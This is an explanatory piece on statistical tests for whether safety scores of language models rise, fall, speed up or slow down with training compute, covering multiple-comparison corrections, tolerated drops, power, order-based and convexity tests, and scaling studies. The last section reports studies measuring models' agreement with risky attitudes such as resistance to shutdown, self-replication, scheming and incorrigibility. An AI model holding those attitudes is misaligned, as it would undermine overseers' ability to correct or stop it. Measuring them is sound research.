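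Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with 5%/4, the next with 5%/3, then with 5%/2 and 5%, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the probability of rejecting any true null hypothesis to at most 5%. Suppose that m of the null hypotheses are true. Until the analyst rejects one of them, at least m hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most 5%/m. The first false rejection therefore requires one of the m true hypotheses to have a p-value of at most 5%/m, and the probability of that is at most m × 5%/m = 5%.

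Holm's method gives the same results in the example, even if the developer wants the 5% to cover rises and falls together, which means testing eight hypotheses. In that case, the first step only just passes, with a p-value of 0.67% against a limit of 0.71%.

Zhao and Kaplan turn these results into two confidence sets for the steps at which the score doesn't fall. The outer set leaves out only the steps where the test shows the score falling, and the inner set includes only those where it shows the score rising. In the running example, the outer set contains all four steps and the inner set contains the first and third. The developer can say with 95% confidence that safety rises at those two steps, but the data don't show whether it rises or falls at the other two.

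Zhao and Kaplan's procedure is more informative than a failed minimum test, as they illustrate with the weekly income of 29,501 people. Average log income fell slightly between ten and eleven years of education, so a minimum test could not establish a steady rise. Their procedure showed that income rose from eleven years to twelve, from twelve to thirteen, and from fourteen to sixteen, and it found no significant fall anywhere.

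The minimum test can also succeed where the Bonferroni correction fails. If all four step statistics were 2, each would exceed 1.645, and the minimum test would establish a rise at every step. None would reach 2.24, so the Bonferroni correction would not identify a rise at any step. The minimum test has a lower threshold because the developer can claim nothing unless every step passes.

The Bonferroni and Holm versions keep their error rates with any number of runs, as long as the individual p-values are valid. Zhao and Kaplan's guarantee is asymptotic. They estimate the covariance matrix, simulate the largest of the correlated step statistics, and use its 95th percentile as the critical value. In their simulations with four equal means, the familywise error rate was about 7% with ten observations per mean and close to 5% with a hundred. A bootstrap critical value lowered the rate to about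 4% in the smaller samples. The simulated critical value was almost identical to Bonferroni's in these tests, so a developer with a few scaling runs loses little by using Bonferroni, which is simpler.

*Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants* (2014) presents a test that, like the one by Baraud and colleagues, can check for falls over longer stretches and controls its error rate at any sample size. The test also locates the intervals where a curve breaks the expected pattern, using the same threshold for each, but it can't show that the curve rises at a given step.

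The results so far for this example apply only to the five trained models. A claim about compute must also account for variation between seeds. With the seed standard deviation of 3 points assumed earlier, the standard error of a step grows from 2.8 to 5.1 points, and the statistics for the first and third steps shrink to 1.37 and 1.57. Neither would be significant even without a correction, so the inner set is empty. The developer can still reject flatness, but can't show a rise at any particular step.

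### Allowing a small drop

A developer may not need every step to rise. It may be enough to know that no step makes the model much less safe. The developer can test this by fixing a tolerated drop δ, a fall in score that is too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that some step loses at least δ points, and the alternative is that every step loses less. The minimum test then needs only one change, which is to add δ to each observed change:

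T_δ = min (Y_{k+1} − Y_k + δ)/√(s_k² + s_{k+1}²).

The developer can conclude that every drop is tolerable if T_δ exceeds 1.645. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test, and a flat series can pass it. It needs no correction for the number of steps, for the same reason as before.

In the running example, the result depends on the second step, where the observed change is −3. For that step, δ has to exceed 3 + 1.645 × 2.83, or about 7.7 points. The data therefore support, at the 5% level, the claim that no step loses more than about 7.7 points. For a claim about compute, the figure is 11.4 points.

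The 7.7-point bound is valid even though it comes from the data. Each step's lower 95% confidence limit is its observed change minus 4.65 points, and the bound is the lowest of these limits. The bound can be wrong only if the limit for the step with the worst true change is too high, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same reasoning doesn't allow the developer to claim 95% confidence that all four limits hold at once.

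Small losses can add up. If each of the four steps lost 2 points, the last model would be 8 points less safe than the first, even though each step was within a tolerance of 3. The developer can detect this by comparing every run with every earlier one, which takes ten comparisons instead of four. The minimum test still needs no correction. In the running example, the worst of the ten is again the fall from run 2 to run 3, so the bound is still 7.7 points, but it now means that no model is more than 7.7 points less safe than any model trained with less compute.

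The null hypothesis can also be that no drop exceeds the tolerance, as in Cox and Shi's version of the decline test. Rejecting it shows that some drop does. With a tolerance of 2 points, neither test is conclusive in the running example. The observed fall is 3 points, but the noise is too large to show whether the true fall is above or below 2.

### Who should set the tolerated drop?

A developer who chooses the tolerated drop after seeing the scores can always make the test succeed. After calculating a bound of 7.7 points, for example, they could decide that a drop of 8 points is acceptable. The bound would still be correct, but they would have no independent basis for concluding that the drop doesn't matter. Choosing the tolerated drop in advance avoids this problem and lets the developer work out how many questions and training runs the test needs.

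The people who set this figure should not benefit from making it generous. Drug regulators, not manufacturers, set the limits within which a generic drug counts as equivalent to the original. For scaling runs, a regulator could do the same, or a developer could have people outside the training team set the figure and publish it before training begins.

Developers should base the tolerated drop on the harm it would cause, not on the precision of the evaluation. The same drop in score multiplies the share of unsafe answers by more when the score is high. A fall from 76 to 74 raises that share from 24% to 26%, while a fall from 99 to 97 triples it, from 1% to 3%. For models that are already very safe, it may be better to limit the increase in the unsafe share as a ratio. A developer that plans to skip evaluations between two compute levels should tolerate only a drop that it would be willing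 to miss.

*SafeStart* (2026), a study of language models that run with fewer of their internal "expert" networks to save computation, shows how to handle a margin set after testing has begun. It uses a margin of 3 percentage points for its safety comparisons and Holm's correction for its main tests. The researchers disclose that they fixed the margin and the list of main tests only after running the first two models, and they report which changes remain significant among the five models run afterwards. This doesn't make the original choices independent of the data, but it lets readers check whether the main findings depend on the first two models.

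*SafeStart* applies its 5% non-inferiority test by checking one end of a 90% confidence interval. This works when each end of the interval has a 5% chance of error. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, warn that 5% equivalence tests and 90% intervals do not always correspond. Calculating one-sided 95% limits directly, as in the running example, avoids the problem.

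A margin set in advance can still be too small for the available data. *Stateful CARS* (2026) tests whether a language-model agent with certified behaviour is as useful as it would be without the certification, using a margin of 0.10 in the agent's reward. Four of the six variants failed because their confidence intervals were wider than the margin. With only 15 tasks, one variant did 0.133 worse and another variant of the same configuration did 0.133 better. The paper attributes the failures to low statistical power and does not treat them as evidence of harm.

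## How large a decline can a few runs detect?

The decline test did not reject in the running example, so the developer needs to know how often it would have rejected if safety had really fallen.

### The power to detect one drop

Suppose the true score drops by d points between runs 2 and 3 and rises steeply at every other step. Noise can then produce a fall only between those two runs, and D is the squared observed fall divided by 8. With a critical value of c, the test rejects if the observed fall exceeds 2.83√c points. The observed fall has a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation 2.83, so

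power = Φ(d/2.83 − √c).

Power of 80% requires the expression in brackets to be 0.84, which means d = 2.83 × (√c + 0.84).

- The refined conditional test's critical value drops to 2.71 when the other steps are very steep, so d = 2.83 × (1.645 + 0.84) = 7.0 points.
- The least favourable threshold stays at 7.66, so d = 2.83 × (2.77 + 0.84) = 10.2 points.

Only the refined test adapts to the steep steps. Cox and Shi warn that a test using the least favourable threshold can have very low power when there are many steep steps.

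Both tests are weak at detecting smaller drops. If run 3 really were 3 points less safe than run 2, as the observed scores suggest, the refined test would detect the drop 28% of the time, and the test using the least favourable threshold would detect it 4% of the time. Failing to reject in the running example is therefore almost no evidence against a 3-point drop.

The 7-point figure is also somewhat optimistic for this series, because the other steps are fairly small. With true scores of 69, 76, 69, 81 and 84, the refined test has about 70% power, because noise sometimes makes the fit pool a third run or the last two, which raises the threshold. The 10.2-point figure is more robust. D is never smaller than the squared fall between two neighbouring runs divided by the squared standard error of that fall, so the least favourable threshold gives at least 80% power for a drop of that size whatever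 the other true scores are.

A lasting decline is easier to detect than a single dip. Even with the least favourable threshold, the test has at least 80% power to detect a drop of 6.6 points or more between runs 2 and 3, if the score stays down afterwards and is otherwise flat. It also has at least 80% power to detect a steady loss of 2.3 points at every step.

For more complicated patterns, simulation is easier than algebra. *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a method for trend tests that also works here. The analyst chooses the true scores, then adds fresh random noise and runs the test 1,000 times. The share of tests that reject the null hypothesis estimates the power, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points when the power is 80%.

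### More questions

The smallest detectable drop is proportional to the standard error, so halving that drop takes four times as many questions. For a claim about compute, the gain from adding questions is limited because they don't reduce the variation between seeds, which was assumed earlier to have a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Claim | Questions per run | Standard error | Drop, refined test | Drop, least favourable threshold |
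|---|---|---|---|---|
| These five models | 100 | 4.0 | 14.1 | 20.4 |
| These five models | 400 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| These five models | 2,500 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Compute | 100 | 5.0 | 17.6 | 25.5 |
| Compute | 400 | 3.6 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| Compute | 2,500 | 3.1 | 10.9 | 15.8 |

*Drop in points that each test detects with 80% power, if all other steps rise steeply. Independent errors, one training run per level.*

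For a claim about compute, the refined test would need a drop of 10.5 points even with unlimited questions.

The developer can also choose the decline to detect and solve for the number of questions. Detecting a 3-point drop between two of the trained models takes about 2,200 questions per run with the refined test and 4,600 with the least favourable threshold. Miller uses a similar formula to compare two models and gets 969 questions for a 3-point difference. That figure is lower mainly because Miller assumes that both models answer the same questions, that their scores on them have a correlation of 0.5, and that answers contain no random noise. Miller also calculates that, with noisy answers and only 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

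Published comparisons are often based on gaps smaller than these. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, notes that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. In the public leaderboard it re-analyses, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### The price of a rise at every step

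Showing a rise at every step requires much larger changes, because the minimum test requires each step to be significant on its own. For all four steps to be significant 80% of the time, each must be significant about 95% of the time. The true rise at each step must then be about 2.83 × (1.645 + 1.625) = 9.2 points, or 37 points from the first run to the last. By contrast, the flatness test reaches 80% power with an even rise totaling about 8 points.

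The total would have to be 74 points with 100 questions per run, and 15 points with 2,500. The running example's gain of 15 points would therefore be just enough with 2,500 questions, but only if it were spread evenly. A claim about compute would still require 57 points with 2,500 questions.

The same arithmetic applies to a tolerated drop. If all five models were equally safe, a developer using 400 questions per run would have an 80% chance of showing that no step loses as much as 9.2 points. With 2,500 questions per run, the developer would have the same chance of ruling out a loss of 3.7 points. A smaller tolerance would probably lead to an inconclusive result even though the models were equally safe.

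Training more models within the same range of compute makes the steps smaller. It also adds steps, and because all of them have to pass, each one needs a larger rise.

| Runs in the series | Rise needed at each step | Total rise needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 17 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 37 |
| 9 | 10.1 | 81 |

*For 80% power with 400 questions per run and independent errors.*

If the developer also had to divide a fixed total of 2,000 questions among the runs, nine runs would need a rise of 108 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

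Extra levels affect the decline test less. With nine runs, the least favourable threshold rises to about 13.2, and the drop the test can detect rises from 10.2 points to 12.6. The refined test would still need a drop of only 7 points if the other steps were very steep, but closer spacing makes those steps shallower.

### What the order of the scores can show

Some tests use only the order of the scores, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate the noise. Romano and Tirlea (2024) study the best known of these, the Mann-Kendall test, in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*. The test counts the pairs in which the later score is higher and subtracts the number in which it is lower. If the scores are independent draws from a single distribution, every ordering is equally likely, so the analyst can compare the observed difference with the differences for all possible orderings.

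*More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) defines the exact p-value of such a test as the share of rearrangements whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The observed order is one of the K! rearrangements of K runs, so the p-value can't be smaller than 1/K!.

| Runs | Possible orders | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 |

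Three runs cannot give a significant result at the 5% level, however large the differences are. Four runs can, but only if they are in perfect order, since a single swap of neighbours raises the p-value to 4/24, or 0.167. Five runs can still give a significant result with one swap like the one in the running example. The same limits apply to a test for a falling trend.

The count loses considerable information. Like a rank correlation, it ignores the size of each difference, as *Extending the Mann-Kendall test to allow for measurement uncertainty* (2021) points out. If three runs scored 60, 75 and 90 with standard errors of 2, the order alone would give a p-value of 0.167, but F would be 112.5, with a p-value far below one in a billion if the standard errors are right.

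The order-based test also makes assumptions. Romano and Tirlea show that the usual Mann-Kendall test can have the wrong error rate, even in large samples, if the observations depend on each other. The 1/K! calculation assumes both that the true scores are equal and that the noise has the same distribution at every compute level. The second assumption fails if scores vary more between seeds for small models than for large ones.

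Training several seeds at each compute level lets an order-based test reach smaller p-values. With three levels, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6 with one seed per level and 1/90 with two, because six runs can be divided evenly among three levels in 90 ways. With two levels and three seeds at each, there are 20 possible assignments, so the smallest p-value is exactly 5%.

Correlations across a handful of models are similarly imprecise. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a ceiling effect in six models and found a correlation of −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to 0.70. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would have required about 29 models. The paper therefore treats the result as inconclusive, not as evidence against a ceiling effect.

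### A growth rate is not a sample size

Statistical theory also describes how the detectable difference changes with the number of runs. Wei and colleagues measure how far a rising series is from flat by its squared distance from its own mean, Σ(θ_k − θ̄)². If every run has standard error σ, the smallest squared distance at which any test can reliably tell a rising series from a flat one grows in proportion to

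σ² √(log K).

The likelihood ratio test, which uses F, achieves this rate. Going from 5 runs to 500 only about doubles the squared distance. If the alternative were any difference among the scores, rather than a rise, the squared distance would grow with √(K − 1), and the same increase in runs would multiply it by about eleven.

This rate is useful for understanding long series, but a developer with five runs can't use it to work out how large a rise must be to be detected. It leaves out a constant multiplier, which matters far more than the square root of log K when K is 5. Wei and colleagues write that they made no effort to find the sharpest constant. With five runs, standard errors of 2 points, a 5% false-rejection rate and 80% power, the constant in their proof guarantees detection only when the series is more than 1,000 points from flat. Direct calculation with the critical value of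 5.05 gives 2 × (2.25 + 0.84) = 6.2 points.

The result is also about telling flat series from rising ones, so it gives no guarantee about detecting a decline. Baraud and colleagues give such a guarantee for their test of monotonicity, but it too contains an unspecified constant, and it holds only when there are enough observations.

### Questions, seeds or compute levels?

A developer with money left over can ask more questions, train more seeds at each compute level, or add levels. In the running example, the five runs use 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units of compute, or 11,111 in all. The largest run accounts for 90% of the total, so repeating the others takes relatively little compute. Three more seeds at each of the four lower levels would add 30% to the training compute. Four new levels, one halfway between each pair of neighbours on a logarithmic scale, would add 32%.

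| Change to the design | Detectable drop between two trained models | Detectable drop due to compute | Question it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 12.7 | |
| 2,500 questions per run | 2.8 | 10.9 | Is one of these models less safe than another? |
| Three more seeds at the four lower levels | 7.0 | 6.3 (10.0 at the last step) | Does training with more compute make models less safe? |
| Four levels in between | 7.0 | 12.7 | Does safety dip between the levels already tested? |

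*Points, for the refined test with 80% power and all other steps steep. Each model answers its own set of questions.*

Adding questions is the best choice when the decision is about particular models, such as which one to release. The developer should generally use the extra answers on new questions instead of repeating old ones. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves that when the total number of answers is the only limit, one answer per question gives the most precise average. In the running example, 1,600 questions answered once would give a standard error of 1 point, compared with 1.4 points for 400 questions answered four times. Repeating questions becomes worthwhile when each new question has a substantial fixed cost.

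Varying the prompts also becomes worthwhile when the questions run out. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as a plan that sampled more questions first and then varied the prompts. With a single prompt, the error stopped falling once every question had been used.

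For a claim about compute, the developer has to balance questions against training runs. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, face a similar choice when they test research ideas by writing several programs for each idea and training each program with several seeds. They use a classical formula that, applied to training runs and questions, gives the best number of questions per run as

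n* = (σ_q/σ_T) √(cost of a training run/cost of a question),

where σ_q is the standard deviation of the score on one question and σ_T is the seed standard deviation. In the running example these are 40 and 3 points. Four hundred questions would be the best number if a training run cost as much as 900 questions. Most training runs cost far more, so the developer should first ask more questions of each model, then put the rest of the budget into seeds.

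The number of seeds needed depends on the measure. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) trained small models for two, five and ten minutes, with three runs at each duration. The average validation loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.285 to 1.153 and then to 1.092, and the standard deviation between runs was below 0.0005. Each improvement was more than 100 times the noise, so a single run at each duration would have shown it. For a safety score with a seed standard deviation of 3 points, an improvement 100 times the noise would be 300 points, which is more than the scale allows.

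Adding compute levels can reveal a dip that falls between the current ones. Five runs spaced tenfold apart provide no direct evidence about a model trained with 30 units of compute. But scores at the new levels are as noisy as the others, so adding levels helps only if the dip is large enough to detect.

The developer can also wait for the first results and then retest one suspicious step. Because the first scores determined which step to repeat, the follow-up test should use only new runs. It then makes a single comparison, so it can use the ordinary one-sided threshold of 1.645. Detecting a 3-point effect of compute with 80% power would take 18 new seeds at each of the two levels, with 400 questions per model. These runs would take 18% of the original series' total training compute for the step from 10 to 100 units, but almost 18 times that total for the step from 1,000 to 10,000 units.

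## Can a test tell whether safety gains are speeding up or slowing down?

A developer planning a larger model may want to know whether safety gains are growing or shrinking. If each tenfold increase in compute has added less to the safety score than the one before, the next increase will probably add little. Cone methods can test for either pattern, but the result depends on how the analyst measures compute and safety.

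### Slopes that never fall

Let x_k be the position of run k on the compute axis, such as the logarithm of its compute. The slope between runs k and k+1 is

b_k = (θ_{k+1} − θ_k)/(x_{k+1} − x_k).

The true scores are convex if the slopes never fall, and concave if they never rise. K runs have K − 1 slopes, so convexity consists of K − 2 inequalities:

b_1 ≤ b_2 ≤ … ≤ b_{K−1}.

Using slopes instead of gains matters when the compute levels are unevenly spaced. A gain of 6 points from a hundredfold increase is only 3 points per tenfold increase, which is slower than a gain of 4 points from a single tenfold increase. To avoid fractions, Sen and Meyer write the condition for three neighbouring runs as

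(x_{k+2} − x_{k+1})θ_k − (x_{k+2} − x_k)θ_{k+1} + (x_{k+1} − x_k)θ_{k+2} ≥ 0.

With equal spacing, this means the later gain minus the earlier one can't be negative. This second difference equals θ_k − 2θ_{k+1} + θ_{k+2}.

Convex sequences form a convex cone, and so do concave sequences. Straight lines belong to both cones because a straight line has a constant slope. Straight lines have the same role here as flat sequences had in the tests for a rise.

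A convex series doesn't have to rise. Scores of 80, 70, 75 and 90 are convex because the steps between them, −10, 5 and 15, keep increasing. The claim that safety rises faster and faster therefore also requires that the first step isn't negative, while the claim that safety rises but slows down requires that the last step isn't negative. Sen tests such restrictions on slope and curvature jointly, but the test's guarantee holds only in large samples.

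### Testing a line or testing convexity

One test takes a straight line as the null hypothesis and convexity as the alternative. Its statistic is the squared distance from the scores to the best-fitting line, minus the squared distance to the nearest convex series. A second test takes convexity as the null hypothesis and any departure from it as the alternative, so its statistic is the squared distance to the nearest convex series. Both critical values come from simulating noise around a straight line.

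With five equally spaced runs and equal, independent errors, the critical values are about 4.15 for testing the line and 6.4 for testing convexity. The same values apply to concavity. In the running example, with compute on a log scale, none of the four tests rejects its null hypothesis.

| Null hypothesis | Alternative | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Convex | 1.03 | 0.28 |
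| Straight line | Concave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Convex | Any departure | 4.64 | 0.11 |
| Concave | Any departure | 5.45 | 0.08 |

The five scores are therefore compatible with steady gains, with gains that speed up and with gains that slow down.

Tests of a line against a convex curve date back at least to Hill's *A Test of Linearity Versus Convexity of a Median Regression Curve* (1962). *A test for linear versus convex regression function using shape-restricted regression* (Meyer, 2003) shows that the exact distribution of a likelihood ratio statistic for this problem is a mixture of beta distributions. The statistic uses the share of the squared distance from the line that the convex fit removes, so it works when the noise level is unknown. With five single runs, that share has to exceed about 98.5% to reject the line, and in the running example it is 18%.

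Rejecting a straight line doesn't show that the scores are convex, just as rejecting flatness doesn't show that they never fall. Sen and Meyer test a line against both convex and concave curves. When they apply the test to data from a cubic curve that is neither, it still rejects the line 77% of the time with 50 observations and 99% with 100.

Baraud and colleagues test for convexity by comparing the average of a middle block of observations with a weighted average of an earlier and a later block. If the true curve is convex, the middle average can lie above the line between the other two only by chance. As with their test for falls, a developer would need repeated runs at some compute levels. Wang and Meyer (2010), in *Testing the monotonicity or convexity of a function using regression splines*, fit smooth curves instead, which suits much longer series.

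A simpler approach is to fit a quadratic curve and test its squared term. In the running example, that term is only 0.4 standard errors above zero. But a quadratic has the same drawback as a trend line, because a positive squared term makes the fitted curve convex everywhere, regardless of the pattern in the individual scores.

### The cost in noise

Comparing two gains takes much more precision than comparing two scores. With three equally spaced runs and a standard error of 2 points, the second difference has a standard error of

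2 × √(1² + 2² + 1²) = 4.9 points.

Three runs give only one inequality to test, so the test is a one-sided comparison with the usual threshold of 1.645. With a standard error of 4.9 points, the gain must change by 4.9 × (1.645 + 0.84), or about 12 points, for the test to detect a violation with 80% power. For example, the true gain would have to shrink from 14 points to 2 to show a slowdown. A drop in score between two runs can be detected with the same power if it is only 7 points.

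The detectable difference between two gains is 12 points for a claim about three particular models. It rises to 22 points for a claim about compute, with the seed standard deviation of 3 points assumed earlier. Even for a claim about three particular models, detecting a 3-point difference between gains would take about 6,600 questions per run, three times as many as detecting a 3-point drop. If the runs share questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the detectable difference for those models falls from 12 points to 8.6.

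Spacing the runs further apart on the compute axis helps more than adding questions. If the true curve is quadratic, doubling the distance between runs makes the second difference four times as large, which improves detection as much as asking 16 times as many questions. Adding runs within the same range helps little. With five runs instead of three, a quadratic fit can detect a difference of 10.6 points between the gains in the two halves of the range.

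Showing that gains grow at every step is harder still. With five runs and a standard error of 2, a minimum test requires each gain to exceed the previous one by more than 8 points. Even if the first gain were zero, the next three would have to be about 8, 16 and 24 points, or 48 in all.

### How the axes change the answer

Suppose three models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute have true scores of 50, 60 and 80. The score rises 10 points with the first tenfold increase in compute and 20 with the second, so it is convex in the logarithm of compute. Per unit of compute, it rises 10/9 ≈ 1.1 points and then 20/90 ≈ 0.2 points, so it is concave in raw compute.

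When each compute level is ten times the last, rising scores are convex in raw compute only if each gain is at least ten times the previous one. The choice between raw compute and its logarithm matters less for detecting a slowdown, because rising scores that are concave in the logarithm of compute are also concave in raw compute.

Whether gains are speeding up or slowing down also depends on the scale used for the scores. True scores of 80%, 90% and 96% at equal steps are concave, because the gains shrink from 10 to 6 points. The log-odds of a safe answer, log(p/(1 − p)), are 1.39, 2.20 and 3.18, which are convex because the gains grow from 0.81 to 0.98. If these were observed scores from 400 questions each, neither curve would be significant, because the second difference would be only 1.1 standard errors below zero in percentage points and 0.4 above zero in log-odds.

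Rescaling the scores or the compute with an increasing function keeps them in the same order, so it doesn't affect whether the true scores are monotone. Whether gains are speeding up or slowing down can depend on the scale, so any such claim should state the scale used, and the developer should choose it before seeing the scores. The logarithm of compute is suitable for deciding on the next tenfold increase, while raw compute is better for comparing more training with other ways to spend the same money.

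The choice of metric can change the shape of a curve even more. Suppose a conversation counts as safe only if the model behaves safely in all ten of its turns. If the turns are independent and each is safe with probability p, the score is p^10. When the per-turn rate rises from 70% to 80% to 88%, its gains are slowing down, but the score for whole conversations rises from 3% to 11% to 28%, so its gains are speeding up.

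In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use this formula, with the parts of an answer in place of turns, to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic as right or wrong, accuracy on long answers jumped with model size. When they counted the errors in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. Over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an extreme case where an underlying score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of scale, but the benchmark records only whether that score has passed a threshold. The benchmark result then makes a single jump between two flat stretches, so its curve is neither convex nor concave.

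However, the metric doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked two knowledge tests during training and found a tipping point even under continuous metrics. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained with different seeds fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. When that happens, the average over seeds can rise smoothly although hardly any model scores near it. The noise between runs is then far from normally distributed, so the critical values above would be unreliable.

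### Rescoring answers before averaging

Converting models' average scores to another scale preserves the order of the models, but changing the points for individual answers before averaging may change that order, for example when a grader sorts answers into three categories.

| | Harmful | Borderline | Safe | Average if borderline = 50 | Average if borderline = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 10% | 60% | 30% | 60 | 78 |
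| Larger model | 20% | 30% | 50% | 65 | 74 |

*Invented data. Harmful answers score 0 and safe ones 100.*

Safety rises with scale under one scoring rule and falls under the other, though both rules rank the categories in the same order. This reversal requires at least three categories.

Survey researchers have the same problem with questions such as "how satisfied are you, from 0 to 10?". Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, re-estimated published results on wellbeing and found that a plausible relabelling of the answers could reverse the sign of about 25% of them. The share rose to about 60% when they allowed any increasing relabelling. They also give a condition that rules out a reversal. For two models, the share of answers at or below each category must change in the same direction. In the table, the harmful share rises from 10% to 20%, but the combined share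 of harmful and borderline answers falls from 70% to 50%, so a reversal is possible.

A weaker condition is enough if the developer can narrow down the scoring rules. *Testing for increasing convex order in several populations* (Liu and Wang, 2003) tests whether the average rises under every increasing and convex scoring rule, using large-sample chi-bar-squared critical values. The shares in the table meet this condition, because the larger model has the higher average whenever a borderline answer earns 50 points or less. But a developer who cares most about avoiding seriously harmful answers would give borderline ones more than 50, and the larger model no longer has the higher average once they earn more than 67.

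### Scores near 100

A score with a maximum of 100 can't keep rising at the same rate, let alone faster. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute halves the share of unsafe answers, from 32% to 16%, 8%, 4% and 2%. The safety score then rises from 68 to 84, 92, 96 and 98, and the gains shrink from 16 points to 2. But the logarithm of the unsafe share falls by the same amount with each tenfold increase, so the shrinking gains are not evidence that extra compute has become less effective at preventing unsafe answers.

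*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, reports that larger Qwen3VL models give harmful answers less often, but that the improvement slows between 32 and 235 billion parameters. The same slowdown could appear if the rate of harmful answers kept falling by a constant proportion, which complicates claims of diminishing returns.

Log-odds have no upper limit, but they magnify the noise in scores near 100. With 400 questions, their standard error doubles from 0.13 at a score of 80 to 0.26 at 96, and a model that gives no unsafe answers has infinite log-odds. If most models in a series score close to 100, a harder evaluation will reveal more about the shape of the trend than a change of scale.

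### Scores that fall and then recover

The best-known U-shaped curves come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the eleven winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance still declined steadily on only four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one.

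Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that such tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. On this account, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models do the easier one and score worse than chance, and large models ignore it. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) gives the example of a physics question about where heat "doesn't flow". Smaller models gave the correct answer the lowest probability of the four options and preferred one that would be right without the "doesn't".

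The recovery was often incomplete. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the U-shaped tasks. The shape also depended on the prompt. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one worked example, the four declining tasks became U-shaped or flat. When the example included step-by-step reasoning, scores on several tasks rose steadily with model size, and scores on one were nearly 100% at every size.

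An average can hide such curves. Wu and Lo sorted the questions in a knowledge test by difficulty and compared 56 models. As compute increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and rose again. At first the two patterns roughly cancelled out, so the overall score barely changed. A safety score that combines easy and hard requests could be flat for the same reason.

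More recent safety evaluations also describe turning points. *SafeRBench* (2025), which tests reasoning models, finds that safety awareness generally improves with size at first, but that further scaling can reduce it because models become too helpful. In *SSP-Bench*, the safety score for Gemma-3 instead falls and then recovers. Between models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, its slopes are about −4, −15 and +3 points per tenfold increase in size. The series is not convex because the decline steepens before the score recovers.

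A convexity test is therefore unsuitable for finding a U-shape. The developer can instead choose a turning point in advance and require both a significant fall before it and a significant recovery after it. As in any minimum test, each comparison can use the 1.645 threshold. With standard errors of 2 points, the fall and the recovery would each have to be about 8 points for the test to have 80% power. Gemma-3's recovery was only 1.1 points. Even if the researchers had chosen the turning point before seeing the scores, they would have needed about 5,700 questions per model for that recovery to be significant.

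## What do controlled scaling runs show about safety?

In controlled series of models, some safety scores rise with compute, others fall, and others hardly change. The researchers mostly fitted trends, so their results show the average direction but not whether scores moved that way with each increase in compute.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Early scaling research found that a language model's overall prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows. The Inverse Scaling Prize looked for exceptions, and its organisers published the results in 2023. In one of the eleven winning tasks, the model has to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word, and larger models were more likely to give the memorised ending. The organisers suggested four reasons why larger models might do worse. Models may prefer memorised text to instructions, imitate bad patterns in their training data, solve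 an easier task than the intended one, or follow examples in the prompt that are correct but misleading.

The contest rewarded tasks on which scores fell, so the winning tasks show that declines happen, but not how common they are. Most of the declines at least partly reversed in larger models, so extrapolating from a steady decline among small models is no safer than extrapolating from a steady rise.

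### Agreement with risky statements

Held and colleagues trained 85 models on each of three datasets: openly licensed text, filtered web pages, and a mixture of web pages and machine-written paraphrases. At each compute budget, they trained models of several sizes, using less text for the larger models to keep the total number of operations the same. They fitted their trends only to the model with the lowest prediction error at each budget.

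To measure risk, the researchers used model-written questions from Anthropic that test for attitudes such as resistance to shutdown. They grouped 28 of these attitudes into five clusters and recorded the average probability that a model gave to the risky answers. For self-improvement, influence and self-replication, that probability rose with compute, so safety fell. For scheming and incorrigibility (resistance to correction or oversight), the probability stayed roughly flat or fell.

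| Training data | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Filtered web pages | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Web pages and paraphrases | +0.02 | −0.39 |

*Change in the probability of a risky answer, in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.*

Even the steepest of these slopes adds up to only 0.8 points over the hundredfold range of compute. The models are also small. The largest training budget, 10^20 FLOPs, is about one five-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. None of the models was trained as an assistant, so their answers are weak evidence of how a finished product would behave.

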